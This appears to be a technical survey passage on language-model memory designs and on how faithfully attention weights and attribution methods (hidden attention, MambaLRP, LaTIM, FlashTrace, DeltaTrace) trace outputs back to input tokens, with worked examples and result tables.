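Making an ordinary fast-weight matrix larger takes more computation per token, because every token updates the whole matrix. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by updating only a few rows. Its memory is a table of slots, each holding a row of numbers. For each token, the model selects 64 slots to read from and 64 to write to, and it updates the second set with a gated delta rule. Slots it doesn't write to stay unchanged.

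Comparing a key with every slot would also take a lot of computation, so the model splits the key into two halves. In the model with 8 billion weights, each half gives 480 scores. Each slot's score is the sum of one score from each half, so 960 scores are enough to address 480 × 480 = 230,400 slots. The model's memory holds about 8 billion numbers, against 2.2 million for a comparable Gated DeltaNet, yet a training step takes only 16% longer.

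Cabannes and colleagues tested the models on 13 retrieval and long-text tasks, with texts of about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens. All the models also had layers that attended to the last 128 tokens.

| Test, for models with 8 billion weights | Gated DeltaNet | Sparse Delta Memory | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tasks | 34.3% | 50.3% | 61.3% |
| Harder test with many competing keys | 1.0% | 4.7% | 58.0% |
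| Hardest test with many competing keys | 0.1% | 1.2% | 29.8% |

The larger memory closed more than half of the average gap but barely helped when a text contained many competing keys. In a separate experiment, Cabannes and colleagues made the keys as different from one another as possible, and accuracy rose about tenfold. Much of the problem was therefore that different keys led to the same slots. Size also mattered, because larger memories did better when the keys were held fixed.

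Sparse writes should make such a memory easier to inspect, because a log could show which tokens led to writes in a given slot. The log wouldn't be a complete explanation, though, because the delta rule computes its correction from all the selected slots together, so content from one slot can affect what the model writes to another.

Training also sets the slots' initial contents, so a slot can contain a mixture of knowledge from training and information from the current text. In a smaller model, starting the slots at zero reduced the average score from 31.4% to 28.0%, still well above Gated DeltaNet's 20.1%. Most of the improvement over Gated DeltaNet therefore came from the size of the memory.

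### Why released models keep some ordinary attention

*Multi-Mixer Models* (2026) names IBM, NVIDIA, Kimi and Qwen among the developers that combine linear layers with ordinary attention. According to Qwen, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers. The version with 397 billion weights has the same three-to-one ratio across 60 layers.

In the smaller model, the fast-weight matrices together hold about 12.6 million numbers. The attention layers' cache reaches the same size after 768 tokens and is about 340 times as large at the model's limit of 262,144 tokens. Each fast-weight matrix has room for only 128 fully separate keys.

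Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi (2026) says it is built on Kimi Delta Attention. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, every fourth layer up to the 92nd, as well as the 93rd, uses a variant of ordinary attention instead. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI has also published the weights, so outside researchers can examine the model's memories directly.

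Hybrid models keep some attention layers mainly for retrieval. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains that these layers preserve the transformer's ability to match items precisely, and that converting the wrong layers to linear attention can damage performance. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) cites experiments in which long-distance recall depended mostly on a few attention layers, while recurrent layers could replace most of the others with little loss.

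The fast-weight layers can still affect retrieval. In the word-pair experiments, they determined which pair an attention layer looked up, and Zeng and colleagues found that earlier linear layers also re-encode each token's identity.

Adding attention also doesn't fix every weakness. *Physics of Language Models* reports on hybrids with several proportions of attention, with the two kinds of layer either in sequence or side by side. None could reliably answer questions that required combining two facts.

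## Do attention weights show what a transformer's output depended on?

A transformer's cache has a separate entry for every token, so its outputs ought to be easier to trace than those of a fast-weight memory. The network computes the attention weights itself and uses them to combine the values, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one word, it seems natural to say the output depended on that word.

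Many researchers assumed that attention weights show what a model's output depended on, and displayed the weights as heat maps over the text. In 2019, three papers debated whether this assumption was right. Their experiments mostly used networks simpler than a transformer, in which a recurrent network processes the text, a single attention layer combines its states into one vector, and a final layer classifies that vector.

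### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights show why a model made its prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, and compared the two rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.37 for movie reviews and only about 0.1 for messages from two sports newsgroups. Ranking words by how much the output changed when each was deleted agreed with attention no better. But when they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on the movie reviews rose to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the state at each word also contains information about the words around it, so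 a weight on that state doesn't apply to that word alone.

Jain and Wallace then kept a trained network's states fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but they found other weights that highlighted "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed this prediction by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every data set, they found very different weights that gave nearly the same output for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes about patients with diabetes, where changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

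Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the states that reach the attention layer, whatever words those states came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Erasing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in networks that attended to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of the documents in each data set kept their label after either erasure.

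Next, they erased items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with erasing them in order of gradient. They considered a good explanation to be a short list of items that the decision needed. In every model whose states mixed information from several words, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

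In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing all the weights to be equal reduced the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. The weights can't explain much there, so they dropped that data set. They also retrained the networks from different random starting points to measure how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights less remarkable.

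Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked on all four data sets they still used, though the weights couldn't differ as much as when Jain and Wallace chose them for each text. On the movie reviews, the imitator's F1 score was 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word separately:

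| Weights given to the simple classifier | F1, diabetes | F1, movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original network | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an imitator | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights are not arbitrary, since they pick out words that help a different classifier find the answer. This shows that the words are informative, but it doesn't show that the original network relied on them. The imitator networks predicted just as well with weights that helped that classifier much less.

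The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations, and agreed that their imitator models should worry anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. How much the weights matter also depends on training. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), shuffling the weights lowered an ordinary network's score on the newsgroup messages by 14 points, but lowered it by 66 points when the network had also been trained to predict masked words.

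### Why a large weight can mean little

A transformer has many attention layers, each with several heads, and this adds further reasons for caution.

An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a token contributed, because the head multiplies the weight by a value vector, which may be very short. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes 0.4, five times as much. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this in BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the larger the weight, the shorter the marker's value vector tended to be (a correlation of −0.69), so the marker contributed little. The softmax weights must add up to 1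 even when no token is relevant to the head, and the marker seems to absorb the weight in those cases.

In many newer models, the first token of the text collects attention in the same way. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that average attention falls steeply with distance. But in a small Llama model, a token 100 places back received about 3.7 times as much attention as one five places back. They attribute this to their sampling, in which the more distant token was at the start of the text.

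The head's output isn't the whole story either. A residual connection adds the token's previous representation to whatever the attention heads return, so much of the result may bypass attention completely. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, calculated how much of each new representation in BERT came from other tokens. Judging by the attention weights alone, the average was 97.1%. Once they included the lengths of the values, the residual connection and the rescaling step that follows it, the average was 18.8%. (BERT may be an extreme case, because most of the words in its input aren't missing and it only has to reproduce them.)

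Tokens also mix from layer to layer, much as words mix in a recurrent network. By the tenth layer, the entry for "Sally" contains information that earlier layers copied from other words. Attention rollout, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to correct for this by following the weights back through all the layers to the input. It assumes that the residual connection contributes exactly as much as attention, but in Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements it contributes considerably more.

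Different weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have values of 10, 20 and 30. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 17, and so do weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that infinitely many sets of weights generally give the same output once a text has at least two more tokens than there are numbers in each token's value. In BERT, each value has 64 numbers, so this applies to texts of 66 tokens or more.

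This objection seems weaker than the others, because the head did use one particular set of weights, and which set it used matters if an input changes. Raising the second value by 10 would add 3 to the output with the first set of weights but only 1 with the second. The proof mainly shows that the weights can't be recovered from the output. Brunner and colleagues apply it by subtracting the part of the weights that cancels out. This removes the peak of attention on the separating marker in BERT's middle layers.

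### Learning which heads to trust

The obvious way to turn hundreds of attention heads into a single heat map is to average their weights. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why this can fail. They gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report on an American football game and asked for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the lengths of the kicker's three field goals. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report, and the token with the highest average weight across all heads seemed arbitrary.

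Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned a coefficient for each head. They took 2,000 examples, blocked random parts of each text 32 times, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. They chose the coefficients so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention best predicted these changes. On new texts, the learned combination was about as accurate as methods that run the model dozens of times for every response, and it took less than half the time of a single run. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same approach for parts of an image, with one coefficient per head, or 1,152 for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads.

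Attention weights contain information about what influenced a response. But identifying which heads provide it took 64,000 runs with parts of the text blocked, and the resulting scores are predictions of the effect of blocking.

### Faithfulness tests on language models

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention on seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attention-based set beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

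The results varied widely. The win rate was 94.9% for a Qwen model judging movie reviews and 47.5% for a Llama model sorting news by topic. Attention did worse than chance in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while gradients did so in 14. This weakens the part of Jain and Wallace's case that used gradients as the standard for judging attention, although they tested different models. It doesn't affect the experiments in which they changed the attention weights.

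The result also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other tokens. When another Llama model judged whether one sentence followed from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% if they deleted the tokens and 42.6% if they replaced them with words from other examples. For Qwen on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. Neither method is clearly right, because deletion leaves a broken sentence unlike anything in the training data and replacement can introduce misleading words. I would trust a result mainly when the two methods agree.

 

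Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between the win rate and the overlap with words that people had marked as justifying the right answer. Looking sensible is therefore not evidence that a heat map is faithful to what the output depended on.

Dangal and Shakya directly changed the attention weights on function tokens, such as prepositions, articles and commas. These tokens can matter for prediction. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances they tested. They then added a constant to the attention score of every function token, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't change noticeably in two models and seemed to get worse in a third. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

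They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it. The experiment supports this for averages. But they boosted every head in every layer equally and confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, so the experiment can't show that one head's weight on one word has no effect.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even when an attention weight correctly shows what an output depended on, it doesn't show why the model attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". They don't consider this a useful explanation, since it leaves out why the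 model attended to that word and not another.

Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal states as sums of a few learned components, ideally with one meaning each. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the states at the two tokens, so it splits into one term for each pair of components:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,b_j\,\bigl(u_i^\top W_{QK}\,u_j\bigr)+\text{remainder}$$

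Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the strengths of the components at the query token and the key token, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the components' vectors. The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the slow weights that produce queries and keys. If two components have strengths of 2 and 3 and the bracketed term is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative bracketed term would lower the score. The remainder covers constant terms and whatever the autoencoder doesn't capture.

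In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads combined a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the component for "name of an aunt or uncle" from what these heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to remove the component in 3% to 10% of all heads, partly because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending to "Sally". When they froze the other heads' attention, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

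Another example shows what a heat map can miss. The model answered yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Information from the word "banana" led to both answers, but different heads carried it. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced the "yellow" component with "red" in the input to these heads' queries, attention switched from one group to the other and the answer changed to no. They found no clear sign that the model first worked out the right colour and then compared it with the one in the question.

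The method explains scores, but the weight on a token also depends on the scores of all the others, and researchers have to look for those effects by hand. It also largely ignores word order. In a multiple-choice question, it showed that heads responded to a component meaning "correct answer", but it left too large a remainder to show fully how the model had identified that answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the scores differently, into a few interpretable directions along which queries and keys match.

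### What separate entries make possible

The main advantage of a cache may be that it allows precise experiments. Researchers can delete a word from any network's input and rerun the network. With a cache, they can also block access to a single entry, in one layer or for one later token, and leave everything else in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured influence by blocking a token's entries in every layer. Researchers can't do this with a fast-weight matrix because it has no separate entries.

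The layers in which researchers block an entry affect what the result means. If they block "Sally" in every layer, no other token can read it. If they block it only in a late layer, other entries may already contain copies of the name. The blocked entry may also contain information from earlier words, so its position in the cache shows which token it belongs to but not everything it contains.

The cache also can't show why the heads attended to an entry. The cache was enough to establish that they attended to the entry for "Sally". To find out that they were selecting for an aunt's name, Kamath and colleagues also needed the slow weights in $W_{QK}$, a separately trained autoencoder to name the components, and an intervention to confirm the result.

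## Can an output be traced back through a recurrent memory to the input?

A fast-weight matrix has no separate entry for each token that researchers could block, but they can use a record of the network's keys, values and gates to calculate how much each earlier token contributed. This calculation is exact for a single memory read. Credit is harder to assign when one token changes how much of another the memory keeps.

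### The coefficient of an old value

With additive writing, the output is a sum of past values, and the coefficient of each value is the dot product of its key with the query. The delta rule allows a similar sum, but later tokens change the coefficients. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, rearrange the update as

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)+\beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

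Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The bracket removes some or all of what the memory would return for the new key. Each old value passes through one such bracket for every later token, so reading with a query gives

$$y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,i}\,v_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\beta_i\,k_i^\top\Bigl[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(I-\beta_j k_j k_j^\top)\Bigr]q_t$$

Researchers call these coefficients implicit attention because they act as attention weights, although the network never computes them. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies each bracket by the decay gate $\lambda_j$.

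The memory from the earlier example stores the value (2, 0) under the key (1, 0), then the value (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8), with a write strength of 1. The second write multiplies the first key by its bracket, which turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). The first value's new coefficient is the dot product of this vector with the query.

| Query | First value's coefficient, additive rule | First value's coefficient, delta rule | Second value's coefficient, both rules | Output, delta rule |
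|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | (1.28, 0.6) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.48 | 0.8 | (−0.96, 0.8) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The query (0, 1) is at right angles to the first key, so under the additive rule it returns none of the first value. Under the delta rule it returns −0.48 times that value, because the correction for the second key has a component along the query. A softmax weight is never negative. For a given query, later tokens can shrink the softmax weights of two earlier tokens but can't change the ratio between them, whereas a delta-rule write can reverse the sign of one weight and leave the other unchanged.

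Gates also change the coefficients. If the memory had decayed by half before the second write, 0.64 would have become 0.32 and −0.48 would have become −0.24. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) notes that the write strength can range up to 2 instead of 1. At a strength of 1.5, writing under a key the memory already holds would give the old value a coefficient of −0.5 for that key.

The same output has another exact breakdown. Yang and colleagues show that the matrix is also the sum of the corrections that the network wrote, each under its own key, and they use this form to speed up training. The first correction is (2, 0) and the second is (−1.2, 1), so reading with the first key gives 1 × (2, 0) + 0.6 × (−1.2, 1), which is again (1.28, 0.6). In this breakdown, the first number in the output, 1.28, is the sum of 2 from the first token and −0.72 from the second. According to the implicit attention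 coefficients, all 1.28 came from the first token.

The two accounts attribute the erasure to different tokens, one to the token whose value shrank and the other to the token that shrank it. Removing tokens doesn't settle which attribution is right. Without the first pair, the 1.28 would fall to 0, an effect of 1.28. Without the second pair, it would rise to 2, an effect of −0.72. These effects add up to 0.56 rather than 1.28 because each includes the whole erasure.

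### Hidden attention in Mamba, RWKV and Griffin

The first researchers to use implicit attention for explanations applied it to Mamba, whose memory decays at rates that depend on the input but has no delta rule. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start from the recurrence

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

and unroll it to get the coefficient with which input $j$ enters output $i$:

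$$\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\Bigl(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i}A_k\Bigr)B_j$$

Here $B_j$ sets how strongly the layer writes the input, each $A_k$ sets how much of the memory it keeps at a later step, and $C_i$ sets how it reads the memory. If the layer keeps half of its memory at each of three later tokens, the coefficient shrinks to an eighth.

Mamba applies this recurrence separately to each channel (each number in a token's representation), so each channel has its own table of coefficients. A small vision model has 384 channels per layer, while a comparable transformer has three attention heads. Ali and colleagues average over the channels to get a single heat map, so positive and negative coefficients can cancel.

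Their coefficients cover only the recurrence. A Mamba layer also has a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, an activation function and an output gate. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) write each of these parts as a matrix, using its values for the current input, and multiply the matrices together. They do the same for Mamba-2, which has an extra normalization step, and for two other recurrent designs, RWKV and Griffin. They leave out biases, the parts that process each token on its own and, for RWKV, a step that mixes each value with the previous token's.

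Both papers tested the heat maps on image classifiers. One test masked pixels from most to least relevant and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Low scores are better, because masking the pixels a model relies on should quickly reduce its accuracy. Another test masked the least relevant pixels first, so high scores are better. A third checked how well the heat map separated the object from the background. The table compares small Mamba and transformer models, using either the averaged coefficients or a version that combines them with gradients.

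| Heat map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Pixels sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, attention only | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.7% |
| Mamba, recurrence only | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.6% |
| Mamba, whole layer | 13.3 | 47.7 | 67.7% |
| Transformer, with gradients | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3% |
| Mamba, recurrence only, with gradients | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7% |
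| Mamba, whole layer, with gradients | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6% |

Ali and colleagues warn that such scores can be used to compare explanation methods for one model but not to compare different models, so the scores don't show that Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer. They suspect that Mamba is simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would improve its score in the first test and worsen it in the second.

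The comparison between the two Mamba methods is sounder, and including the whole layer helped in both masking tests. In language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion weights, it improved one perturbation score by about 2% and another by 10% to 13%. Wolf and colleagues found a similar trend for RWKV, but explanations that cover only part of a layer can be misleading. When they omitted only the convolution, the share of correctly sorted pixels fell from 79.6% to 70.0%, which was worse than the 72.4% from the recurrence alone.

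The last column measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier can rely on parts of the image outside the object. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) reports an image for which a Mamba model's prediction depended partly on a Chinese watermark. A faithful heat map would highlight the watermark and therefore score lower on this test.

People already use these coefficients in applied work. Shirali and Narasimhan (2025), in *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA*, took a program that uses a transformer to judge how well two proteins fit together and replaced the transformer with a vision Mamba. To keep the program explainable, they average the hidden attention of Ali and colleagues over all heads and layers.

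### Passing relevance backwards

Implicit attention describes one layer at a time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a Mamba model's output back through all its layers. The method divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units of the next layer down, and so on until it reaches the input. The shares should add up to the same total at every layer.

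A simple way to trace an output back to the input is to multiply each input by its gradient, but in Mamba this changes the total relevance from step to step. If the memory returns 3 and the output gate is 4, for example, their product is 12. The gradient for the 3 is 4 and the gradient for the 4 is 3, so each gets a relevance of 12, and the total doubles to 24. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, so each gets 6 and the total stays at 12. For the activation function and the recurrence, it treats the numbers that depend on the input, including $A$, $B$ and $C$, as constants.

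Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored each method by deleting words or image patches in order of relevance. The score is the difference between the results of deleting the least relevant first and the most relevant first, so a random order scores about 0. On movie reviews, with a model of 130 million weights, MambaLRP scored 1.98, the gradient-based version of hidden attention 1.19, and the simple gradient method 0.08. On images, the scores were 4.72, 2.68 and −0.02, in the same order.

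Most of the improvement came from holding $A$, $B$ and $C$ constant. Without this step, the score on images fell from 4.72 to 0.14, while leaving out the rule for the output gate reduced it only to 4.02.

But these constants determine what Mamba keeps in memory. Suppose the memory holds 10 from one token, and the next token adds nothing to it and sets $A$ to 0.1. The memory then returns 1. Tracing relevance back through the recurrence gives the first token 1 and the second 0, although the output would have been 10 without the second token. Implicit attention has the same limitation, because it shows that the first token's coefficient is small but not which later token made it small. Someone who wants to know why a model ignored an instruction could miss the word that caused the memory to drop it.

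The method is still useful for checking whether a model drew its answer from the right part of the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey in a long stretch of repeated filler and asked a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to find it. The tokens with the highest relevance matched the passkey's position. They note that in other cases a model can produce the right token while relying on irrelevant text, which can't be detected by measuring accuracy alone.

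### One token's contribution to another

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) splits each output vector of a Mamba layer into one vector per earlier token. The simplest version scores each token by the length of its vector. This accounts for the size of what the token contributed as well as its coefficient, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for transformers. Since a length can't be negative, a token that subtracts something gets the same score as one that adds it.

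The split isn't exact in an ordinary Mamba model, because the activation function comes after the convolution mixes neighbouring tokens. The function turns 1 into 0.73 and 2 into 1.76. If two tokens each supply 1, applying the function to each separately and adding the results gives 1.46 instead of 1.76. Pitorro and Treviso still treat the tokens separately, because this gave a smaller error than the other approximations they tried. In a Mamba-2 model with 48 layers, the average error rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last.

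They also retrained the model without the activation function, which makes the split exact. Its translations scored 83.3 for quality, compared with 83.4 before. An engineer who wants a traceable memory could therefore choose a slightly simpler layer with little loss of translation quality, at least for a model of this size (370 million weights).

Pitorro and Treviso trained small models to repeat a string of 50 tokens, a task where the relevant input tokens are known. Each copied token should depend on its original or on one of the original's immediate neighbours. In Mamba-2, LaTIM distinguished these input tokens from the others with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for hidden attention. In the original Mamba, LaTIM scored 0.88 and hidden attention 0.84.

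MambaLRP scored 0.40 on this task, worse than guessing, although it had outperformed every method it was compared with in the deletion tests. This is probably because the two evaluations measure different things. LaTIM's maps came from the single layer in which the model had learned to copy, while MambaLRP combines all the layers into one set of scores for the final output.

A similar problem affects their translation test, which compared each method's map with word alignments between German and English. LaTIM's error rate was 0.47 for the smallest Mamba model, against 0.79 for hidden attention and 0.65 for MambaLRP. But 0.47 is the result for LaTIM's best layer, and a user without the correct alignments wouldn't know which layer to choose. When Pitorro and Treviso combined all the layers, the error rate rose to 0.67. The exact version of LaTIM had an error rate of 0.46 and the approximate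 version 0.47, so the test isn't very sensitive to whether a map describes the layer correctly.

### When the answer follows a long chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends most directly on that reasoning, which makes it harder to trace back to the input, whatever the model's design. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied an existing relevance method to Qwen3-8B, a transformer. As the reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. The method ranked 26% of the relevant input tokens in the top tenth when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when the model reasoned first.

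The method, FlashTrace, traces the answer back in several hops. The first hop divides the credit for the answer between the input and the reasoning. The second hop traces the reasoning tokens back in turn, weighting each by the credit it received. If the first hop gives 10% of the credit to the input and 90% to the reasoning, and the second hop traces 40% of the reasoning's credit to the input, then after two hops the input has 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, or 46% of the credit.

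FlashTrace scores a contribution $z$ to a vector $y$ by how much smaller $y$ would be without it:

$$\text{score}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

The bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in a vector. If $y$ is (3, 4) and $z$ is (2, 0), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If $z$ is (−2, 0), removing it would make $y$ larger, so the score is 0. FlashTrace therefore can't show that a token counted against an answer. Pan and colleagues also say that the score measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, not its direct causal effect, so they check it with deletion tests.

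FlashTrace's main advantage is speed. It processes a whole span of text at once instead of one token at a time, so it explained 5,000 generated tokens in under 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. Tracing every reasoning token separately gave slightly better deletion scores (0.116 versus 0.128, where lower is better) but took about 15 times as long.

### Dividing up a measured difference

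Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, run the model on the original prompt and then on a reference prompt, in which they mask every token they want to explain by replacing it with the end-of-sequence token. In both runs, they calculate the log-probability of the model's response to the original prompt, including its reasoning. If masking cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability falls by about 2.3. DeltaTrace divides this difference among the masked tokens so that their scores add up to 2.3. A token's score is positive if it made the response more likely and negative if it made the response less likely.

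DeltaTrace divides the difference by working backwards through the model, as ordinary training does, but with a different kind of slope. Training uses the gradient, which is the slope at one point and is accurate only for very small changes. Suppose a unit squares its input, and the input is 1 in the reference run and 3 in the original run. The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 predicts a change of 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4, and multiplying that by 2 gives exactly 8.

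When two numbers that are multiplied together both change, DeltaTrace splits the credit for the change in their product between them. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 5 to 10, the product rises from 1 to 8. The weight gets its change times the average value, 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, and the value gets its change times the average weight, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The two shares add up to 7, the full change in the product. Unlike MambaLRP's treatment of the recurrence, this split gives credit to whatever changed the weight.

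The Gated DeltaNet layers need an additional step because keys, values, queries and gates all change at once, and every write affects later reads. DeltaTrace divides the change in a layer's outputs twice, swapping the roles of the original and reference runs the second time, and averages the results. Each division adds up to the measured change, so the average does too.

In the two-pair example, this average falls halfway between the two earlier accounts. Suppose masking set both tokens' keys and values to zero and changed nothing else. One calculation would then give the first token 1.28 and the second 0, and the other would give them 2 and −0.72. DeltaTrace would average these to get 1.64 and −0.36. The second token's score would be negative because it erases part of the first, an effect that implicit attention would miss.

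This is also the Shapley value for the two tokens, since it averages their effects over both orders of adding them. With more tokens, DeltaTrace's scores may differ from the Shapley values, because it averages only two calculations per layer instead of averaging over all possible orders. The equal split is a convention in either case. All three pairs of scores add up to the measured difference of 1.28, as required, so that requirement can't determine which pair is right.

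### Where DeltaTrace wins and loses

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks that Pan and colleagues had released with FlashTrace. In their main test, they masked tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the area under the curve of the response's log-probability. The table shows this score, called RISE, for some of the tasks, and lower scores are better.

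| Task | FlashTrace, Qwen3-8B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3-8B | FlashTrace, Qwen3.5-9B | DeltaTrace, Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| Combining several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.128 | 0.070 | 0.209 | 0.143 |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Finding the values of two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Finding the values of four keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
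| Finding the values of eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Following a variable through ten steps | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.156 |

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. It did worse than FlashTrace on all three tasks that required several different keys. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace was compared only with FlashTrace. It did better on nine tasks and worse on the same three and the ten-step variable task.

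A second score, MAS, also measures how well the size of the attribution matches the loss of log-probability. On this score, DeltaTrace was best on 11 tasks for Qwen3-8B and on 12 for Qwen3.5-9B. It again did clearly worse on the task with eight keys, scoring 0.589 to FlashTrace's 0.439 in the hybrid model (lower is better).

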